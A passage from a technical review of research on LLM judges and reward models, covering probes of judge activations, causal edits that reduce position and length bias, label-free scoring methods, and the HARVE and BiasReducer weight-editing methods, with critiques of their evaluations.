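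This matches the prediction but doesn't support the explanation very strongly. Each test used 80 human grades, so chance alone produces correlations of around 0.11 in either direction. Grading one answer at a time doesn't remove length bias either, since reward models grade that way and still have it. The judges may have had little relevant information. On Samiksha, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.09 between human grades and those of 14 untuned judges, including some of the largest commercial models. Fine-tuning three of the open models barely improved their agreement with people. For other single-answer tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining information from several layers does bring judges closer to human scores.

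### Decodable, influential, used

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about the information in a judge's activations:

- **Decodability:** a reader can predict the human label from the judge's activations.
- **Causal influence:** changing the activations changes the verdict.
- **Causal use:** the judge relied on the information that the probe reads when it reached its verdict.

A judge may have ignored the typos in a response even if a probe can count them from the judge's activations and editing those activations changes the verdict. The activations also encode many other things, which the edit may have disturbed.

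The probe results show that information can be decoded from the judges' activations, and the experiments below show that the activations causally influence the verdicts. The study doesn't show that the judges use the decoded information to reach their verdicts. It also found almost no correlation (0.06 across 39 judges) between how early in the network a judge's verdict can be changed and how much a probe improves on that verdict.

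A probe that predicts human labels is useful for repair whether or not the judge relied on the same information. But unless the judge did rely on it, we can't say that the judge had reached the right assessment and then failed to report it.

### Changing activations inside the judge

For the causal experiments, the researchers edited the activations of 41 judges while they ran. In one experiment, they swapped the two responses, copied one layer's activations at the verdict position from the swapped run into the original run, and let the later layers run as usual. The earliest layer at which this changed the verdict on most pairs was a median of 58% of the way through the network, while the logit lens didn't match the final verdict until 91%. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

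Middle layers therefore already hold information that can decide the verdict, which later layers can use but the logit lens can't yet decode. *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result with a different method. It traced judgments in three model families to a small shared set of components that feeds separate output branches for different answer formats.

Position bias depended partly on a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so this repair transferred much better than the fitted probes did.

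To correct length bias, the researchers found a direction in each judge's activations along which length varies and projected it out. Their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. Agreement with human labels didn't change.

If length bias were the main cause of these judges' errors, removing it should have raised agreement. In the two-entry example from the first section, setting the weight on length to zero fixed the error, but it would have produced a tie if the weight on correctness had been close to zero. The judges look more like this second case, since their verdicts were no better than chance on the length-balanced LLMBar pairs. They need a readout that gives more weight to quality, and a projection can't supply one.

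The results don't show whether a new head on the last layer would be enough. On LLMBar, a reader fitted to the final layer's lens value reached 58.2%, while one that used every layer reached 73.8%. This doesn't fully test the last layer, because the lens reduces its vector to a single number, which a fit can only shift, rescale or reverse. There is a similar hint from reward models, where a reading from a middle layer had a correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the model's own score. If the useful information fades or becomes harder to extract in later layers, a repair would have to read from the middle of the network.

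### The same labels spent on other repairs

Probes need human labels, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared them with other repairs on the same items, with a budget of 256 labels. These comparisons used the lens probe, the weaker of the two probes on LLMBar.

The first comparison tested the probe against changes to how the judge is prompted or sampled, using six judges and four benchmarks. The one-order verdict scored 56.8%. A majority vote over five sampled verdicts raised this to 58.1%, averaging over both orders to 60.0%, and telling the judge to ignore length and position to 61.7%. The probe reached 68.2%. Its advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat each other method by 17 to 21 points. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 1 to 5 points worse.

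A stronger judge can get much of the same improvement without a probe. In Zeng and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 with their best prompt scored 82.8% on the adversarial pairs, close to the residual-stream probe's average across the 50 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar and found that the more accurate ones also had less position and length bias. The weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the responses was reversed, while releases of the stronger MiniMax model changed 12% to 15%. Results from small open models may therefore overstate how much a probe would add to a current frontier judge.

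The comparison with LoRA used four judges and three benchmarks:

| With 256 labels | Mean | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 55.0% | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Lens probe | 63.4% | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| LoRA | 72.4% | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% |

The probe achieved about half of LoRA's average gain and about three quarters of LoRA's gain on LLMBar. The paper describes the probe as flat on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the probe's accuracy there was 7.5 points below the verdict's, while LoRA added 8.6 points.

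Full fine-tuning did worse than the probe. The researchers trained all 23.6 billion parameters of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 other pairs. The fine-tuned judge scored 65.9%, compared with 70.0% before training and 75.3% for a 41-parameter probe on the original judge. Much of the drop was on safety questions, where fine-tuning cut accuracy from 71.6% to 56.9%. Without them, the fine-tuned judge beat the original by 2.5 points but was still 6.6 points behind the probe. The researchers used untuned default settings, so they don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general. The result does show that fine-tuning can damage the judge, a risk that a probe avoids because it leaves the judge unchanged.

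LoRA can change the representation and a probe can't, but LoRA's 9-point lead over the lens probe may overstate how much of the error lies in the representation. The lens probe uses only one number per layer, and a better probe of the same frozen judge might close part of the gap. On LLMBar, the residual-stream probe beat the lens probe by 9 points across the 50 judges, and LoRA beat it by 11. These two figures come from different sets of judges, so they are only roughly comparable.

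LoRA may also have learned the length cue more thoroughly. Its 88.1% on LLMBar is 8 points above the score from always picking the shorter response. The residual-stream probe kept 68.6% after the surface controls, but there is no equivalent figure for LoRA. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LoRA may have learned the annotators' convention for which responses count as safe, which a better probe on the frozen activations might also have learned.

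Separating these explanations would require a comparison like the one on MultiNLI, where researchers fitted the same kind of head before and after training the network. If a new head on the LoRA-trained judge clearly beat an equally flexible head on the frozen judge, with surface features controlled in both, the difference would show how much LoRA had improved the representation.

On JudgeBench, refitting the readout with a probe and changing the network with LoRA on 256 labels both gave a score of 53.7%, a point below the original verdict. The judges probably make these errors because they can't solve the problems, and a few hundred preference labels are unlikely to fix that.

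## Does a probe recover the judge's own assessment or learn a new one?

Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted their probes to human labels, which leaves open what the probes measured. A probe may recover an assessment that the judge had already made, or it may learn to make a new one from other information in the activations. The argument for the second possibility runs as follows:

1. A judge's activations encode a great deal about a text besides its quality, such as its topic, length, tone and grammar.
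2. Those features partly predict which response people prefer.
3. Logistic regression finds the weighting of features that best predicts the labels, whether or not the judge ever combined them that way.
4. A probe can therefore agree with people even if the judge never assessed the responses. The judge would have supplied a detailed description of the text, and the labels would have supplied the assessment.

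The first three steps are hard to dispute. How much the fourth explains depends on what a probe can compute, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features. Take the LLMBar question about what happened in Catalonia on a certain date. Telling which of two responses answers it requires comparing each response with the question. A weighted sum can't make that comparison from features that describe the question and the response separately, for the same reason that no linear head could solve the earlier example in which the product of two entries determined the answer. If a linear probe picks the response that follows the instruction, either the judge's layers had already made the comparison or the labels correlate with something simpler, such as length.

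### What the checks can show

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In their control task, each word is assigned a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, including in the test set. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the activations encode part of speech. They found that popular probes of the time were not selective.

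The shuffled-label test in the 50-judge study doesn't measure how much a probe can learn by itself, because the test labels are random too, so even a very flexible probe would score about 50%. A control task for judges would need an arbitrary rule that also holds for new pairs, such as labeling whichever response has more words ending in "-ing" as better. If a probe learned that rule as easily as it learned human preferences, its success on preferences would be weak evidence that the judge had assessed anything.

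Belinkov's 2022 review of probing adds that even a good probe shows only a correlation between a representation and a property. Other checks help to narrow down the explanation:

| Check | Result that suggests the judge made the assessment | Another possible cause of that result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a score without using human labels | It does about as well as a trained probe | The most prominent difference between the responses happens to go with quality |
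| Train a separate text encoder on the same labels | The probe on the judge does clearly better | The judge has richer features of every kind |
| Apply the probe to another dataset | Accuracy holds up | Both datasets contain the same cue |
| Apply the probe to another judge | Accuracy holds up | The judges encode length and style alike |
| Remove the probe's direction from the judge | The verdicts get worse | The removal also damages other information |

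A failed check isn't conclusive either. A probe fitted to too few labels, for instance, may transfer badly even if the judge did make the assessment.

### Scores from the judge's own probabilities

A method that uses no human labels can't have learned the task from them. Lai and colleagues built such a method, LAGER, for judges that grade one response at a time. It applies the logit lens to every layer and takes the logit z_l(s) that layer l gives to each possible grade s. It then combines the layers and computes an average grade:

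z(s) = Σ_l w_l · z_l(s), P(s) = e^z(s) / Σ_s′ e^z(s′), score = Σ_s s · P(s)

The average grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities, retains information that the printed grade discards. A judge that puts a probability of 0.6 on grade 7 and 0.4 on grade 6 prints a 7, and so does one that puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 9, but their averages are 6.6 and 7.8.

The basic version gives every layer the same weight w_l. A second version fits the weights to a small set of human grades, once per model. The table shows rank correlations with human grades, averaged over three benchmarks and over prompts with and without written reasoning.

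| Judge | Printed grade | Average grade, last layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |
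| Mean | 0.426 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.496 |

About three quarters of the average gain needed no labels. This is good evidence that the judges already represented information that was missing from their grades, although much of it was just the finer detail lost in rounding.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared label-free scores directly with trained probes. They first showed how coarse printed grades are. On a scale of 1 to 10, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher grade on 61.2% of pairs, and an equal or higher one on 88.3%, so it tied on 27%. They then tried three other readouts: the average grade, the probability of "yes" when asked whether the response is good, and a linear probe at the position where the grade comes next. These are the average accuracies over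 ten sets of pairs, with tied grades broken at random:

| Judge | Printed grade | Average grade | Probability of "yes" | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first two judges, some label-free score matched the probe, so the probe's training added nothing on average. But the best label-free score differed between them, and for Qwen3 the average grade did 10 points worse than the printed grades. A developer would need at least a few labels to choose between the scores. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't follow the prompts for the two label-free scores, so only the probe improved on its printed grades.

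The results were quite different on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where probes gained the most. Mukherjee and Sitaram also averaged the logit-lens readings over all layers there, without fitting anything, and reached 46.1%, barely above the order-averaged verdict and far below the fitted probes. The untrained reading was wrong at every depth. If these judges encoded which response was better, it wasn't in a form that their own vocabulary matrix reads, and the probe needed labels to find it.

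### Finding a direction without labels

Some assessments might still be easy to find along other directions. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, looked for one by running the judge twice on each pair. The prompt asks which of two texts is, say, more coherent. It then continues with a sentence that names Choice 1 as the answer in one run and Choice 2 in the other. The researchers record the last layer's activations at the final token, φ₁ and φ₂, and compute

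d = (φ₁ − μ₁) − (φ₂ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages over all pairs. The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share, and the averages remove the constant difference between the words "1" and "2". The hope is that d mostly reflects whether the named choice fits the judge's own assessment.

The label-free probe is the first principal component of d, the direction along which d varies most. Someone still has to determine which end means "better", which takes one bit of information. The supervised probe is a logistic regression on d. Both probes can pick up surface features such as length, because whether the named response is the longer one also differs between the two runs.

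Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of their datasets concern the quality of summaries and stories, and three concern common sense, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story. For every model except the smallest, the label-free probe agreed with the correct labels better than the prompted verdicts did. Probes trained on 5,000 labels did better still, especially on text quality.

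Part of this advantage may come from the prompt. The paper describes a sentence leading up to the choice only for the probes, while the prompted baseline compares the probabilities of "1" and "2". Villuri and colleagues found that such comparisons can misrepresent a judge that would have begun its answer with another word.

The transfer results for Llama-3.1-70B are harder to explain this way. The figures below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms. Each probe was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

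| Tested on | Label-free probes | Supervised, trained on ROCStories or MCTACO | Supervised, trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (news summaries) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.65 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.66 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.67 |
| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.87 |
| MCTACO (timing of events) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.79 |
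| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.62–0.75 |

A probe trained to pick sensible story endings ranked news summaries better than a probe trained on other news summaries. This is the best evidence in these studies that a probe can recover an assessment the model had already made. A natural explanation is that the model computes something like "this choice is right" for many tasks, and that a probe finds it more easily from clear-cut labels than from subjective ones. Length or style is unlikely to explain the result, since the two tasks have so little in common on the surface.

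The supervised probes' directions were nevertheless almost unrelated, with cosines close to zero, while most label-free directions had cosines above 0.7 once their signs matched. Maiya and colleagues suggest that supervised probes pick up details of their own task. Noise could produce much of the same pattern. Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 activations per token, more than the 5,000 training examples. In the noise model from the theory section, two probes that estimate the same direction from separate sets of N pairs have an expected cosine of roughly

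1 / (1 + dσ²/(Ns²))

where d is now the number of activations. With N = 5,000, this is 0.71 for a strong signal (s = 2σ) but only 0.13 for a weak one (s = 0.5σ). Dissimilar directions therefore don't prove that the probes learned different things.

A causal test gave less support to the idea that the probe recovers the judge's own assessment. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then asked for verdicts on MT-Bench as usual. The F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, so the judges didn't need that direction to reach their verdicts. Other directions may carry the same information. The probe also reads a token that already names a choice, and the model may represent "the answer just given is right" differently from "this is the answer to give".

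The probes also help answer whether a new head on the last layer is enough, which the 50-judge study left open. On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe still performed best in the last layer. Lai and colleagues found that agreement with human grades fell near the top of the network, but they used the fixed vocabulary matrix on each layer, whereas Maiya and colleagues fitted a new direction. On these tasks, then, the last layer may well retain information that the model's own readout does not extract, and a new head can fix that kind of error.

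### One evaluator behind several answer formats

Feldhus and colleagues tried to isolate the part of a model that does the judging. In one example, Gemma-3-12B read two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the connections that produce each kind of answer in five models, and called the components used for both kinds the "latent evaluator".

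Switching off these components destroyed the models' ability to grade. But in Qwen2.5-7B, it barely changed accuracy at checking factual claims, which went from 81.5% to 84.0%. Switching off an equal number of random components cut that accuracy to 48.0%. The shared components therefore seem fairly specific to judging. Gemma-3-12B was an exception. Its accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals.

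To test whether the shared part carries the assessment from one format to another, Feldhus and colleagues copied its activations from a run that gave the top grade into a run that would otherwise have answered "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the answer on at least 99% of pairs in four of five tasks. Across all models, it flipped more than half the answers in only 7 of the 24 model-task combinations, five of them with Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the failures to the fragile output branches, but acknowledge that the shared activations may sometimes be specific to one format.

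They also found a single direction in the shared components that works as a grade without training on human labels. On most combinations of model and task, its rank correlation with the correct labels was within a few points of a supervised probe's. On small preference datasets, it beat the printed grade in four of five models. Moving the activations along this direction also changes the model's grade, in one example from 3 to 4, whereas the direction that Maiya and colleagues removed had no such effect.

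For errors where the judge's answer changes with the format, this supports the view that its representations contain the correct assessment even when its output doesn't. It is weaker evidence about length bias, which could arise in the evaluator shared by all formats and affect them equally.

### Where the labels supply the assessment

Other results fit the objection better. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce grades from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. DeepSeek graded solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and fluency. The probes were usually trained on fewer than 100 examples per grade. Their predictions were often close to DeepSeek's grades, and much closer than the grades the small models gave when prompted. Li and colleagues conclude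 that evaluating a text takes less capacity than generating one.

But the probes learned to predict DeepSeek's grades, which may differ from the small model's own assessment. Some of the classifiers were random forests and small neural networks, which can combine features in ways the small model never did. The study's baselines include RoBERTa, a text encoder, fine-tuned on the same grades. This is the right kind of comparison, but with so few examples, even a clear win over RoBERTa could mean only that newer models' features need fewer labels.

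Girrbach and colleagues trained a second set of probes without preference labels or any other assessment of individual responses. They treated responses from stronger models as good and responses from weaker models as bad. These probes averaged 73%, 78% and 79% on the three judges, nearly the same as the 73%, 78% and 80% for probes trained on preference data. A probe may therefore be able to score well on these benchmarks by detecting whatever separates strong models' writing from weak models' writing, which could be real quality or only polish.

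Another way to test a probe is to give it questions that the model can't know the answer to. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for facts, using OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. (This is a different Ye from the one behind *Freeze then Train*.) Linear probes for whether an answer was correct scored 71% to 83% on facts from the training data and 51% to 64% on later events. The drop suggests that the probes mostly relied on what the models had learned, but it may be exaggerated, because the researchers kept only the later questions that every model had always answered wrong. JudgeBench comes closest to such a test for judges, and the probes found almost nothing there, so they evidently can't solve hard problems for a judge.

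A judge's own assessment may also differ from what people want. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 42 judges on tasks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Averaging several judges' scores moved the result toward the judges' shared view rather than the human one. In such a case, a probe that matches human labels has departed from the judge's own assessment, so its success doesn't show that the judge already agreed with people.

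The evidence from the adversarial LLMBar pairs is mixed. The untrained readings failed, and the fitted probe transferred badly to RewardBench 2, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to LLMBar. But Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones. Those probes lost less accuracy than prompting did on all but one subset, and they can't have learned the adversarial set's reversed cues from its labels. Some of the judges' errors on adversarial pairs probably occur after the model has computed something useful, but a good part of the accuracy of a probe fitted to those pairs comes from their labels.

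### Why a repair can work either way

Whether a probe recovers the judge's own assessment or learns a new one matters for claims about what the judge already represents, but a head that ranks new responses correctly is useful either way. With 5,000 labels, Maiya and colleagues' supervised probes even outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models of all three sizes, although the gap was smaller on common sense than on text quality.

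The distinction still affects how much labeled data a repair needs and how far a developer can trust it on new data. Lai and colleagues could fit one set of layer weights per model and reuse it on every benchmark, because the weights only adjust how the judge's existing grades are read. A head that has learned its assessment from labels may need new labels whenever the prompts or the models being judged change. A developer can find out which applies without causal experiments, by testing the head on labeled pairs from the new setting and comparing it there with the order-averaged verdict and the average grade, neither of which needs training.

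## Editing the final weights of a reward model

A developer can change a reward head's weights, w, directly instead of refitting the head to thousands of preference pairs. HARVE and BiasReducer, two 2026 methods from work led by Shuang Liu, look for directions in the representation, h, that are associated with overrated answers and subtract them from w. Subtracting them is equivalent to projecting the same directions out of h, so it can help only if h already encodes what makes an answer good.

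### What reward models represent

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what h encodes with the MRMBench benchmark. They froze a range of reward models and fitted linear probes to the head's input vector. The probes predict labels for six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses. One version of the benchmark has two classes per property, such as correct and incorrect, and a harder version has three.

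Harmlessness was easy to decode from some models. Of the 16 in the main comparison, the best reached 90.9% with two classes and 87.3% with three. Correctness was much harder to decode. The best three-class score was 51.5%, and the largest class makes up 40% of the training data. The best two-class score was 74.5%, but the two models that reached it fell to 27% and 28% with three classes, so their probes had probably learned little more than a default answer. The complexity scores may be high for the same reason, since five models scored exactly 90.9% and 87% of the training responses belong to one class.

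Correctness is therefore among the hardest properties for a linear head to detect, and it matters most for errors like the one in the cat example. Comparing two responses to the same prompt may be easier than labeling one on its own, because whatever they share cancels out.

Huo and colleagues also probed several layers of two reward models, and the last layer did best in both. But in the 50-judge study, useful information seemed to fade toward the output. Reward training may explain the difference, because it shapes the last layer's vector specifically for a linear head. Probe accuracy also seems to matter in practice. Across ten reward models that the researchers trained, it correlated at 0.89 with the quality of the language models trained on their rewards, compared with 0.78 for accuracy on RM-Bench.

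In 2024, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues used probes of this kind in an earlier reward model, ArmoRM. They froze a network that had already been through reward training and fitted 19 linear heads to it, with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network uses the prompt to set how much each head counts. To counter length bias, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of one head's weights from another's.

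On ordinary preference data, the helpfulness and correctness scores rise and fall almost together, as do the safety, honesty and harmlessness scores, even though the heads' weight vectors are close to perpendicular. The covariance between two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the heads' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation h. Perpendicular heads therefore still give correlated scores if responses that vary along one direction usually vary along the other too. For this reason, removing only the "verbosity" direction can leave much of the length bias in place.

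### HARVE: subtracting the directions of known flaws

To develop and test HARVE, Liu and colleagues created RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. In one pair, a tenant withholds rent because of mold and faulty heating, and the flawed answer supports its advice with a made-up court case. The other 419 are the pairs in LLMBar.

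Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but all had weak spots. One type of flawed answer omits hedges such as "likely" and "generally" and states its conclusions as certain. On pairs with this type of answer, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE edits a reward model as follows:

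1. Find the three or four legal and professional categories in which the model does worst, using about 20 training pairs per category.
2. In each of these categories, keep only the pairs where the model scores the flawed answer higher.
3. For each remaining pair, subtract the good answer's h from the flawed answer's h. Average the differences within the category and rescale the result to length 1. This gives one direction per category.
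4. Stack the directions and compute perpendicular axes that span them, because the directions overlap. The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in this span.
5. Replace w with w − αPw, choosing the strength α on a separate set of pairs.

Along any of these directions, the new score difference is (1 − α) times the old one. Liu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 3 and found that accuracy usually rose at first but could fall again when α was too large. The values they selected range from 1.10 to 2.50, all above 1, so the edited heads penalize what the old heads rewarded. At 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times as large as the old reward.

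Any α above 1 also guarantees that the edited head scores the good answer higher on average across the misranked training pairs in a targeted category. The direction is the average difference between the answers in those same pairs, so the old head must give it a positive score, and the edit makes that score negative. With a single category, the edit is the same as one step of the perceptron, a learning rule that corrects a linear classifier by subtracting the examples it got wrong. HARVE does fit the head to labeled mistakes, though Liu and colleagues call it training-free because it involves no gradient descent. It needs only 21 to 48 mistakes per model because the two answers in each pair differ in little besides the flaw.

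### HARVE's results and its fine-tuning baseline

The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer on test pairs. "Targeted" covers the categories that supplied the directions, and "other" covers the rest. The LoRA columns show the stronger of the two fine-tuning baselines.

| Reward model | α | Targeted, original | Targeted, LoRA | Targeted, HARVE | Other, original | Other, LoRA | Other, HARVE |
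|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| GRM 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 75.7% | 80.1% | 76.6% |
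| Skywork 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted categories, 13.7 points more than the stronger baseline. The figures in their table average 24.0 and 16.6 points instead. They also state that accuracy on the other categories improved for all eight models, but it fell for three of them, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On those other categories, LoRA gained an average of 2.2 points and HARVE 1.0.

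The fine-tuning baseline was weak. It trained LoRA for three passes on 942 pairs, only 157 of them from RewardHackBench, at a learning rate well below those commonly used with LoRA. For some models it barely changed anything. The researchers chose HARVE's strength separately for each model but used the same LoRA settings for all of them. They also froze the reward head during fine-tuning, so the baseline couldn't change the one part that HARVE edits. A better test would have been an ordinary logistic regression on the same pairs, starting from the old head. Without that comparison, the results show that a small change to the head can fix these errors, but not that projection is the best way to find that change.

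Most of the gain depends on having examples of the flaw. On the LLMBar pairs, which were not used to derive any directions, HARVE added an average of 5.7 points where the wrong answer was off topic and lost 1.1 points where polished writing hid an error. Two models account for most of the off-topic gain. Across both kinds of pair, the average gain was about 2.6 points, roughly a tenth of the gain on the targeted categories.

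Some of the larger gain may also come from how the benchmark was made. GPT-5-mini rewrote every flawed legal answer, in both the training and the test pairs. If its rewrites leave a trace in h, the average difference includes that trace along with the flaw, and the edited head can score well by penalizing the trace. The skin-lesion classifier had a similar problem with pasted patches. LLMBar has no such rewrites, which may be one reason the gains there are smaller.

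### Why removing style alone didn't help

Liu and colleagues also tested whether HARVE's directions merely capture style. For each reward model, they computed a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good answers with the shortest quarter. They then split each flaw direction into components parallel and perpendicular to the style direction, and removed each component separately.

Removing style alone lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, with results for single models ranging from −15.4 to +8.6. Removing only the perpendicular part of the flaw direction added 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction added 16.7. The researchers conclude that the flaws come from interacting directions.

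A linear head only adds up contributions, though, so they can't interact. The result can arise simply because accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a flawed answer gains 0.5 points from style and 0.5 from a confident legal tone, and loses 0.3 for its error, which puts it 0.7 ahead. Removing either advantage leaves it 0.2 ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both puts it 0.3 behind. When an evaluator has several biases, correcting one may therefore appear to achieve nothing until the others are corrected too.

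In another analysis, the paper overstates the evidence that misranked pairs better isolate what the head rewards. The flaw directions have an average cosine of 0.24 with the head when only misranked pairs are used, and −0.05 when all pairs are used. But a pair counts as misranked only if the head gives its difference a positive score, so this selection raises the cosine almost automatically.

### BiasReducer: choosing edits without preference labels

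HARVE requires examples of the flaw. BiasReducer prepares a set of edits in advance, then selects which to apply for a new dataset without using data on which responses people preferred.

It starts from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a vector of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder turns the vector h into feature values f, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training minimizes

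‖h − ĥ‖² + μ·Σ|f_j|

where the second term pushes most feature values to zero. The hope is that single features then correspond to things people can recognize, such as bold type. Two earlier projects used such features to build new reward models: SARM puts the reward head on top of them, and SparseRM trains a small head on the features most relevant to preferences.

Liu and colleagues train their encoder on the differences in h between preferred and rejected responses, using about 54,000 pairs. They reserve one coordinate for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Extra loss terms push the length coordinate, for example, to follow differences in word count. For most attributes, they also use rewritten responses to set which way the coordinate should move when the attribute increases. Another coordinate absorbs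 changes common to all rewrites, a safeguard HARVE lacks. On held-out data, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with their attributes, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The next step turns each coordinate z into an edit of the head. The method computes C, the covariance between h and z over the source data, and sets

w_new = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

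At λ = 1, the covariance between the new score and z, w_new·C, is zero, so the score no longer has any linear relationship with the attribute on that data. For each attribute, the method aims to change scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out source pairs by more than 2 points. Because the change in scores is proportional to λ, it picks the largest λ within that limit.

Average gains on the three benchmarks were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points with the covariance, but only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 when the researchers instead removed the direction that the decoder associates with the coordinate. The correlated heads of ArmoRM suggest that this is because many things in h change along with length in real responses, and the covariance includes all of them. It also includes any real quality that goes with length, which is why the method needs a limit on lost accuracy.

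For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes once by how strongly the original scores vary with each attribute and again by how much each prepared edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the top edit alone or up to four edits together, keeping the combined loss on source data within 2 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench and length first on a set of chat responses.

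### What the gains measure

The table gives BiasReducer's accuracy averaged over five reward models, next to two baselines made by fine-tuning the same models. The first baseline adds preference pairs built from the source data, following the RRM method. The second adds pairs made by rewriting responses to change a single attribute.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewrites | One edit | Up to four edits |
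|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

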